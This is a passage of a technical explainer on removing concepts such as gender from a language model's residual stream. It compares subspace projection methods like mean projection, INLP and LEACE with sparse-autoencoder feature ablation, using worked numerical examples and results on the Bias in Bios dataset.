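# Removing a concept from a language model's residual stream: ablating sparse-autoencoder features or removing a learned subspace

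## What it means to remove a concept from a model's activations

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, from which researchers can infer much about the text, such as whether a noun is singular, whether a statement is true, or whether the person in a sentence is a woman. Concept removal means editing the activations to eliminate one such variable while preserving the model's performance on other tasks. This definition is close to the one in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024).

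People remove concepts from a model's activations for different reasons. A linguist can test whether a model uses parts of speech to predict the next word by deleting that information and checking whether the predictions get worse. An engineer may want to remove gender information from a classifier of job applicants that relies on gender when it should rely on work experience. A developer may want to stop a model from supplying certain factual knowledge.

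There are two main ways to remove a concept from a model's activations. One learns directions from labelled examples and deletes them from every activation. The other uses a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each activation into parts, then switches off the parts that represent the concept. Both are based on the same view of how a model stores information.

### The residual stream, probes and directions

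Most current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding of the token alone. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

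Layers read from the stream and write to it through linear maps, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. An edit at one layer therefore reaches every later layer, although those layers may write the concept back in using information from other token positions. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read and write it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept such as gender, and we look for a direction in the space instead.

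The classic evidence that concepts are directions comes from word vectors. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single gender vector separates the male word from the female one in each pair. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace how this observation grew into the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions. They argue that the claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. Their best example is a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish black stones from white ones in its activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but classifiers trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99%. "Gender" is similarly ambiguous,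 since some studies use it to mean the difference between "king" and "queen" and others use it to mean the stereotypes in a sentence about a nurse.

To find a direction, researchers usually train a probe, a classifier that predicts a concept from activations. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation h and a weight vector w, adds a constant, and predicts "woman" or "man" from the sign of the result. The weight vector is a direction in the residual stream. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information that activations contain. Later paragraphs discuss what these findings can show about the model itself.

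Removing a concept sometimes requires deleting more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) identified circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) re-examined the weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found seven discrete clusters arranged in a circle, with almost nothing between them. Deleting one direction of the plane containing the circle collapses it to a line on which most of the days remain distinct, so both directions must be removed.

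In the general case, a concept corresponds to a subspace, the set of all vectors formed by combining a few directions. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) define a concept's subspace this way in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, but warn that a model may store the same information redundantly. Two different subspaces can then each be enough to identify a person's gender, so it is a mistake to speak of "the" gender subspace.

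### Deleting a direction

Suppose that a probe has supplied a direction w, scaled to length one. The dot product h·w measures how far the activation h extends along w, and orthogonal projection subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − (h·w)w

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (5, 0), and the direction to remove is w = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·w = 3, and subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) from h leaves h' = (3.2, −2.4), whose dot product with w is zero. A second activation, (1.4, −4.8), has a dot product of −3 with w, and removing its component along w also gives (3.2, −2.4). If the first activation came from a text about a woman and the second from a text about a man, and they differed in nothing else, the later layers now receive the same input for both.

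For several orthogonal directions, the formula subtracts one such term for each. An affine version also adds a constant vector, which sets the removed coordinate to its dataset average instead of zero. Without this constant, h' is the closest vector to h that has no component along w. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, reports that earlier work favoured orthogonal projection for this reason.

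### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation into a list of strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

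f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each dictionary entry is a feature, with a fixed decoder direction d_i and an activation strength f_i that varies from token to token. The function σ typically replaces negative numbers with zero, and training usually penalises both the distance between ĥ and h and the total activity in f, so most strengths are zero for any given token. Training does not specify what a feature should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards, mostly by inspecting the texts on which the feature is active.

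The rebuilt vector never quite matches the original, and the gap between them is the reconstruction error, ε. By definition, then,

h = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + b_dec + ε

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, and the reconstruction error ε still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Researchers usually add ε back to the reconstruction so that an unedited activation passes through unchanged.

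The two-number example shows why the error matters for removal. An SAE without a bias might reconstruct (5, 0) as 2.8 units of the direction (0.6, 0.8) plus 3.9 units of the direction (0.8, −0.6). The sum is (4.8, −0.1), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0.1). Feature ablation subtracts the contribution of chosen features, so ablating the first feature would remove 2.8 of the original 3 units along (0.6, 0.8). The other 0.2 would remain because it is part of the error, which ablation doesn't change.

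### Gender in short biographies

Much of the work on both methods uses the same test case, the gender of the person described in a short professional biography. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept English passages that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, which gave them 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, with a median length of 72 tokens. A classifier must predict the occupation from the text after the opening sentence. In their invented example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse, and the classifier is given only the text saying that she graduated from Lehigh University in 1998 and has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support.

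The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that this binary scheme is a simplification and leaves out people who do not fit it.

What makes the dataset useful is that gender and occupation carry separate labels but go together in the world. The counts published in *Balancing the Scales* (2024) show how unevenly:

| Occupation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 |
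| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 |
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 |

An occupation classifier can identify nurses more accurately by relying on the word "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues found that deleting first names and pronouns from the text narrowed the gap between the genders but didn't close it. They compare the remaining clues to gender to the sound of candidates' shoes in a blind orchestra audition. Editing the activations is an attempt to remove the information those clues carry as well.

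Marks and colleagues trained a classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted occupation perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) counts the full dataset among the standard benchmarks, where the task is to erase gender and keep occupation.

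In the full dataset, those two aims conflict. *TaCo* (2023) calculates that guessing a person's gender from occupation alone is right at least 62% of the time, whereas always guessing "man" would be right about 54% of the time on the counts in *Balancing the Scales*. If the occupation stays perfectly readable, gender can therefore still be guessed with at least 62% accuracy. In the balanced test set of Marks and colleagues, that minimum drops to 50%.

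### When a concept counts as gone

Researchers mean at least three things when they call a concept removed, and an edit can meet one of these standards and fail another.

The most common standard for removal is that probes can no longer predict the concept from the activations. *LEACE* defines this precisely as guardedness, which means that no classifier in a stated family can predict the concept from the activations with lower expected loss than a constant guess. Whether a concept counts as removed therefore depends on the family. Suppose only one coordinate carries gender, with all women at 0, half the men at −1 and half at +1. The best linear probe makes a constant guess because the two groups have the same average, but a probe that can square its input separates them without error. A guarantee against linear probes may still be enough for an engineer whose own classifier is linear and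 takes the edited activations directly as input.

A linguist may remove a concept from a model's activations to find out whether the model uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, argue that a successful probe shows that a property can be extracted from an activation but gives no evidence that the model uses it. They instead delete the property, run the rest of the model and observe how its predictions change. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) divides this test into four questions: whether the model contains the information, whether its predictions get worse once the information is deleted, whether the drop in performance is larger than after deleting the same amount of random information, and whether restoring the information also restores performance. The third question requires a matched random control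 because almost any damage to an activation can make predictions worse.

*LEACE* acknowledges that what it means for a model to "use" a concept is often vague and depends on the application, but it gives a necessary condition, which is that the model's outputs must carry information about the concept. If no classifier as powerful as the remaining layers can read the concept, those layers cannot use it. A linear probe is much weaker than a stack of transformer layers, so the layers may still use a concept that linear probes cannot detect. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether a model already uses a property from whether someone could fine-tune it to do so. Several well-known criticisms of removal methods had tested only the latter.

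For a developer who wants to suppress knowledge, a concept counts as removed only if later training cannot bring it back. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning the edited model on paragraphs about the erased topic that leave out the answers to the test questions. If accuracy returns, the edit had only hidden the knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) observed recovery even after fine-tuning on unrelated material. One explanation it proposes is that erasure often moves a model's weights only slightly, so nearly any further training may push them back. Both papers study edits to the weights. A projection applied while the model runs leaves the weights unchanged, so the concept returns as soon as someone switches the projection off.

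Whichever standard applies, an evaluation should measure both completeness, which is how fully an intervention removes the target concept, and selectivity, which is how far it leaves everything else unchanged. Canby and colleagues estimate both with probes trained on separate data from that used to build the intervention, one probe for the target and others for properties that should survive. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same method. (Some older probing papers use "selectivity" for the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on nonsense ones.) Both measurements are needed because an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, while setting every activation to zero removes the target completely, along with everything else.

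How to trade them off depends on the purpose. A test of reliance needs good selectivity, because if deleting gender also damages information about occupation, a drop in the classifier's accuracy no longer shows that it was relying on gender. An engineer who only wants a fair classifier of occupations can accept damage to anything the classifier does not need. A developer of a general-purpose model has to preserve what its other users need, and also needs the removal to last.

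## The case for removing a learned subspace

Supporters of subspace removal argue that labeled examples already define the concept to be removed. If a set of biographies is marked "woman" or "man", those labels define gender for the purpose at hand, and supporters see no reason to search for it again in a general-purpose dictionary of features. They would find where the activations of the two groups differ and delete only that part. They most value that the deletion can come with a proof that no classifier in a stated family can recover the concept from the edited activations on a stated dataset. This is a stronger result than the failure of one particular probe.

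The methods differ in which direction they delete, and four points are enough to show why that matters. Suppose that each activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that the data consist of four equally common cases, adapted from an example in *LEACE*:

| Text about | Activations (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|
| A woman | (2, 1) and (0, −1) |
| A man | (0, 1) and (−2, −1) |

For women, x₁ = x₂ + 1, and for men, x₁ = x₂ − 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore determines gender exactly, although x₂ alone carries no information about it.

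### Difference of means

The simplest method subtracts the men's average activation from the women's and projects out the resulting direction. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the method sets the first coordinate of every activation to zero. Each group then consists of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no classifier can separate the groups.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, call this method Mean Projection. A concept with n values needs n − 1 such directions. They prefer it to projecting out the weights of a trained classifier because an average takes every point into account, while many classifiers ignore most of the data. A support vector machine, for instance, finds the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends only on the points at the edge of each class, and the interior points may still be easy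 to separate after the projection.

A few extreme points can pull an average away from most of the data. Suppose that ten men all sit at 0 on a line, nine women sit at 1 and a tenth woman sits at −9. The two averages are equal, so projecting out the difference between them removes nothing, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 people correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version that uses a multi-dimensional median and has a worst-case guarantee, but it takes too long to compute in high dimensions, so they recommend the mean in practice.

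### A probe direction, and INLP

Projecting out a probe's weight vector, the obvious alternative, can leave some of the concept linearly readable. In the four-point data, the best linear probe computes x₁ − x₂, so its weight vector points along (1, −1). Projecting out that direction replaces both coordinates with their average, which puts the women at 1.5 and −0.5 and the men at 0.5 and −1.5. The original probe now outputs zero for everyone, but a refitted probe with its threshold at −1 can still classify three of the four cases correctly.

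A probe's weights describe the best way to read the concept, which may not be the direction in which the groups differ. The probe subtracts x₂ because this reduces the noise in x₁, even though x₂ carries no information about gender.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with the leftover information by repeating the step. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

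1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project its weight vector out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and continue until no classifier does better than always guessing the commoner label.

Each classifier trains on data with no component along the earlier directions, so the directions are mutually orthogonal and the combined edit is a single orthogonal projection. In the four-point example, the second classifier finds the direction (1, 1). Deleting it sends every activation to (0, 0), so INLP removes x₂ along with gender.

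The method improved on choosing directions by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe, a collection of word vectors, using the words most strongly associated with either gender. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% before the edit to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated these experiments, one mean projection removed the gender information that INLP took 10 to 15 rounds to remove. INLP did better on some measures, including how well the word vectors matched human judgements of similarity, but adding random projections after the mean projection produced the same gains. This suggests that much of the change INLP's later rounds make to the space has little to do with gender, which complicates using INLP to test what a model relies on.

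### Adversarial erasure

INLP trains the best classifier at each round and deletes whatever that classifier used. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead look for the projection that leaves the best classifier as badly off as possible. They set this up as a game. One player chooses a projection P that deletes k directions, and the other chooses the linear predictor θ with the lowest loss on the projected activations:

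max over P, min over θ: average loss of θ on Px

When the predictor is a linear regression and k is 1, the game's exact solution is to project out the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP's first round would instead project out the regression weights, which generally point in a different direction. In the four-point data, the covariance points along (1, 0) and the regression weights along (1, −1).

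The paper gives no such formula for classification. The search is also hard because the average of two projection matrices is not usually a projection matrix, so the set of candidates is not convex. The paper's algorithm, R-LACE, enlarges the set to include all those averages, which are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. It then alternates between improving the predictor and improving the matrix.

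Ravfogel and colleagues tried R-LACE on the biographies, using activations from BERT, an early transformer language model. Before the edit, a linear probe identified gender with 99.84% accuracy. After R-LACE deleted one direction, accuracy fell to 52.16%, slightly below the 53.52% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on occupation fell only from 79.91% to 79.21%. Deleting INLP's first direction left gender accuracy at 99.30%. They found it surprising that deleting one direction could be enough, since earlier work had found many different directions from which a classifier could predict gender.

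### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* explains that result with a theorem. Write x for an activation and z for the label, with z = 1 for a woman and z = 0 for a man. The theorem concerns convex losses, meaning that the loss on an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the log loss used to train most probes are both convex. Three statements are then equivalent:

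- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, whichever convex loss one chooses.
- The two classes have the same mean activation.
- The label has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activation.

The last two are easy to connect. Let p be the share of women, μ₁ and μ₀ the mean activations of women and men, and μ = pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀ the overall mean. The covariance between activation and label, σ, is

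σ = E[zx] − E[z]E[x] = pμ₁ − pμ = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Both classes contain examples, so p(1 − p) is not zero, and σ is zero exactly when the class means are equal. By the same equation, σ and the difference of means point in the same direction, so a projection that removes one also removes the other.

Next, suppose the means are equal, μ₁ = μ₀ = μ, and take any linear predictor b + w·x. Its average prediction is b + w·μ for both the women and the men. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the predictor's average loss on each group is at least the loss from giving everyone in the group that average prediction. A constant predictor that always outputs b + w·μ therefore does at least as well as the original predictor.

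For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant under log loss. The best constant gives everyone the probability p of being a woman. Now let the predictor have a weight vector w, and increase it slightly from zero. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to w at that point is

E[(p − z)x] = pμ − E[zx] = −σ

If σ were not zero, a small step along σ would give a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant predictor. So σ must be zero, and the means must be equal.

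With a two-valued label, σ is a single vector, which is why one direction was enough for R-LACE. The proof does not cover the example of the outlying woman because accuracy is not a convex loss. A threshold can reach 95% accuracy on those data, even though a probe trained with log loss would output a constant. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. AUROC is 90% in that example. The claim "defeats every linear probe" therefore applies only to convex losses.

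### LEACE

Suppose we edit activations with an affine map, r(x) = Px + b. The covariance between the edited activation and the label is Pσ, where σ is the covariance between the original activation and the label, so the concept is linearly gone exactly when Pσ = 0. P must therefore delete the direction σ, but many maps do this, and they move the points to different places. Difference of means uses an orthogonal projection. LEACE uses the map with the smallest average squared distance between r(x) and x, and its formula for a two-valued label can be derived in a few steps.

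Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, and assume that it has an inverse. The best linear guess at the label, measured from its average, is

t = σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)

The covariance of any linear function of the activation, a·x, with t is aᵀΣΣ⁻¹σ = aᵀσ, which is also its covariance with the label. The function is therefore uncorrelated with the label exactly when it is uncorrelated with t.

Each coordinate of r(x) should be as close as possible to the original coordinate while having no correlation with t. Ordinary regression solves this problem: predict the coordinate from t and keep the remainder. The covariance of x with t is σ and the variance of t is σᵀΣ⁻¹σ, so subtracting the prediction gives

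r(x) = x − σ σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

The formula measures the concept with the regression probe's weights, Σ⁻¹σ, and subtracts the result along the difference of means, σ, whereas earlier methods used only one of these directions. Because the argument handles each coordinate separately, the same map is still the best if some coordinates matter more than others. *LEACE* proves this for every distance that comes from an inner product.

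For a concept with more than two values, σ becomes a matrix. The map then rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, projects them orthogonally, and reverses the rescaling.

In the four-point data, μ = 0 and

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], σ = (0.5, 0)

The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1], [−1, 2]]. That gives σᵀΣ⁻¹ = (0.5, −0.5) and σᵀΣ⁻¹σ = 0.25, so

r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (0.5, 0) × 0.5(x₁ − x₂)/0.25 = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂, 0) = (x₂, x₂)

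The mean squared change under LEACE is the average of (x₁ − x₂)², which is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. Projecting out σ gives (0, x₂), and the mean squared change is the average of x₁², which is 2. After either edit, no linear predictor of the label does better than a constant guess, because x₂ has no covariance with the label. LEACE makes a smaller change because x₂ is correlated with x₁ and provides a good estimate of the part of x₁ unrelated to gender, which the orthogonal projection discards.

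| Method | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Mean squared change | Accuracy of a refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe direction | both coordinates equal (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 75% |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 50% |
| Difference of means | (0, x₂) | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | 50% |

LEACE's advantage over difference of means depends on correlations and unequal variances among the coordinates. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations, deleting the component along the concept direction is already the LEACE solution. LEACE is also quick to compute. *LEACE* reports that the method ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE on the BERT biographies. It needs only running totals of means and covariances, so there is no need to store the activations.

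An oblique projection such as LEACE can make a vector longer, while an orthogonal projection never does. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (1, 1). In the LEACE paper's experiments, applying LEACE throughout a language model made the activations at certain layers of some models grow until the computation broke down. The paper's remedy is to mix the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Both matrices satisfy Pσ = 0, so any weighted average of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

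SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, uses the freedom in P differently. It removes the concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and the label of another task, such as occupation. This protection can greatly stretch some vectors. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers a map that deletes one direction and leaves another unchanged. If the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99.

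### Subspaces learned from behaviour

All the methods so far look for directions that predict a label, and a model may make no use of those directions. A second family starts from what the model does. Its best-known member is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced. DAS needs no label for the activation itself. It needs a hypothesis about a variable inside the model that is precise enough to predict how the output would change if the variable took another value. The search then repeats these steps:

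1. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and record an activation from each.
2. Rotate both activations with the same matrix R.
3. Replace the first few coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source.
4. Undo the rotation and let the model finish its computation on the base input.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the one that the hypothesis predicts.

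Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. To remove the variable, one would project out the chosen coordinates of the rotated space instead of replacing them.

The paper uses a tiny network to show why the rotation matters. The network computes whether two inputs are both true, and its first layer rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit contains some of both. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, copying the first input from source to base should change the answer to "true", but copying the first hidden unit leaves it at "false". Once DAS has undone the rotation, each coordinate matches one input, and copying the first coordinate changes the answer to "true".

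Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved as a variable for the relation between the two words should, with 100% interchange accuracy. Further tests showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words and did not encode their relation separately. Deleting the subspace would therefore have removed the words' identities as well as their relation.

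### The dormant-pathway objection

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raises the more basic objection that a subspace can pass the swapping test even though the model never uses it. Adding two directions together can produce such a subspace. The first, called disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on anything later in the model. The second, called dormant, stays constant on normal inputs but would change the output if it varied. When two inputs differ along the disconnected direction, a swap along the sum also moves the activation along the dormant direction, which changes the output.

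Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Replacing the base's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, but the third unit still holds 1.

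Deletion has the same problem. Projecting that direction out of (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x) and makes the output 0 for every input. Judged by its behaviour, the network has lost x, but anyone can still read x from the first or third unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Earlier work had found that attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and later heads use it to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the residual stream after layer 8 and on the hidden neurons of that layer's MLP, the sublayer that processes each token's vector on its own. The earlier work had found no significant role for the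 MLP.

They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a difference in log-odds. A reduction of 100% cancels the preference, and anything higher reverses it on average:

| What they swapped | Residual stream | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 123.6% | −8% |
| The DAS direction | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| The DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 13.5% |

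Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, while swapping one direction within it cancelled nearly half of that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared after removing the part of it that doesn't affect the layer's output. The layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. The residual-stream direction kept almost all of its effect after a similar removal, and the paper argues that subspaces there are less prone to this problem.

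In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, dispute that these are illusions. They see them as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across units. Activations vary along whatever directions the inputs produce, and some of those directions may be ones that later weights ignore.

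They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects good directions. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries x. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this vector from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula of Makelov and colleagues requires a vector of length one, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it makes the output 5, so the third unit passes. The "illusory" direction passes too, because the toy network has a single output and both directions reduce to the same vector. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the labels "illusory" and "faithful" are artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. In a real transformer, they say, such a rotation would have to mix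 separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

The reply's objections to the measurements are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find any structure. They point out that the log-odds measure would show a reduction of about 50% if the probability of the correct name fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, with no change in the answer. They also object that a second experiment, on factual recall, fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and so gave no evidence that the direction would work on other facts. Makelov and colleagues had defended the log-odds measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

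The two groups agree about the residual stream, the case that matters most for concept removal. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and reached an interchange accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Subspaces learned from behaviour therefore look more trustworthy in the residual stream than in the MLP, but a change in behaviour is still weak evidence that the activation no longer contains the concept.

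### Limits that supporters accept

Every method here needs labels or, for DAS, a hypothesis that predicts outputs. The labels also determine what is removed. If they come from pronouns, the edit removes what predicts pronouns, even if that differs from what people mean by gender. *Hidden not Deleted* adds that LEACE guarantees nothing about unrelated tasks, since it only keeps the overall change small. Once fitted, the map works on unlabelled text. If labels are also available when the model runs, *LEACE* gives an edit that is at least as small and shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean.

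The guarantee covers only linear readers. On the GloVe vectors, a small nonlinear network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP. *LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form* (2023) expresses doubt that anyone can block every nonlinear reader without badly damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) first applies a form of LEACE, then tries to make the entire distributions of the classes match.

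Finally, the guarantee is exact only for the full dataset used to compute the means and covariances, not for subsets of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that gender may still be readable among the nurses even when it is unreadable across all the biographies. Suppose nurses and surgeons are equally common, and half of each group are women. If women score one unit higher than men on some coordinate among nurses and one unit lower among surgeons, the overall means are equal and LEACE changes nothing. INLP reduced this problem by training each round's classifier within one randomly chosen occupation.

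Edits at several layers have the same dependence on the data used for fitting. Each edit changes the activations at every later layer, so maps fitted separately to the unedited model may fail when they are applied together. *LEACE* therefore fits the maps from the first layer up, each on activations changed by the earlier maps.

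## The case for ablating sparse-autoencoder features

Every projection in the previous section needs labels that separate the concept from whatever should survive, and sometimes nobody has such labels. If every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, the gender labels and the occupation labels divide the biographies in the same way. The difference of means is then the same for gender and occupation, so projecting it out removes both. LEACE has the same problem, and solving it requires biographies of female professors or male nurses.

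Supporters of feature ablation reply that a sparse autoencoder learns from general text, in which gender and occupation do not always go together. Its dictionary may therefore contain separate features for female pronouns and for nursing. A person can look at the texts that activate each feature and ablate the features about gender. This changes the activation at a token only if one of the chosen features is active there, while a projection changes almost every activation. Someone who inspects the features that drive a classifier may also find a cue that nobody had thought to label.

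### Subtracting a feature

Call the chosen set of features S. Feature ablation subtracts what each of them contributes at the current token:

h' = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in S

Researchers often encode h, set the chosen strengths to zero, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error, ε = h − ĥ. This takes more steps than subtracting Σ fᵢdᵢ directly from h but gives the same result. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the edited strengths gives ĥ − Σ fᵢdᵢ, and adding ε gives h − Σ fᵢdᵢ.

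Some experiments skip the last step and give later layers the edited reconstruction, ĥ − Σ fᵢdᵢ, which lacks both the chosen features and the error. In the earlier two-number example, ablating the first feature while keeping the error turns (5, 0) into (3.32, −2.24), which still has 0.2 units along that feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8). The edited reconstruction, (3.12, −2.34), has none. The removal looks more complete only because this edit discards everything the SAE missed, including 0.1 of the 4 units along the other feature's direction, (0.8, −0.6).

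These losses are not small in a real model. When Marks and colleagues replaced the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with its unedited reconstruction, the next-token loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. Comparing an edited reconstruction with the untouched model therefore mixes the effect of editing the feature with the effect of the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each edited reconstruction with the unedited one.

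Researchers also differ in the value they give a chosen feature:

| Intervention | New strength of the feature | Tokens that change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Those where the feature is active |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a dataset | Nearly all |
| Negative clamping | A fixed negative number, −c | Those where the feature is active |

Mean ablation subtracts (fᵢ − f̄ᵢ)dᵢ, where f̄ᵢ is the feature's average strength. This adds f̄ᵢdᵢ on tokens where the feature is inactive, so the edit also changes unrelated text.

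Negative clamping subtracts (fᵢ + c)dᵢ wherever the feature is active, which goes well beyond deleting its contribution. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove some knowledge of biology from Google's small Gemma models, and used negative clamping because zero ablation did not work. They tested a gemma-2b-it feature that was active on text about natural selection and adaptation, using a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 changed very little. At around −20, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence, while its loss on ordinary web text barely rose.

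Clamping features to large negative values might disrupt the model whenever biology comes up, with the SAE's encoder detecting the topic. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the same triggers but pushing along the decoder directions of random features. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less of the biology knowledge, so the directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked just as well, so negative clamping can suppress an answer without removing the concept behind it.

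### Choosing the features

An SAE has thousands of features, and a person can examine only a few closely. To interpret a feature, people usually look at the passages on which it is most active and the tokens whose probability it raises. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable such displays were, from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen SAE features 52.8. The 30 features with the most influence on an occupation classifier averaged 81.5. Raters often described a feature by its topic and missed the grammatical pattern it responded to, for instance labelling a feature that responded to plural nouns "text about politics".

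To decide which features are worth reading, researchers can estimate how much each one affects an output m, such as the classifier's log-probability for the right occupation. Setting a feature to zero changes m by approximately

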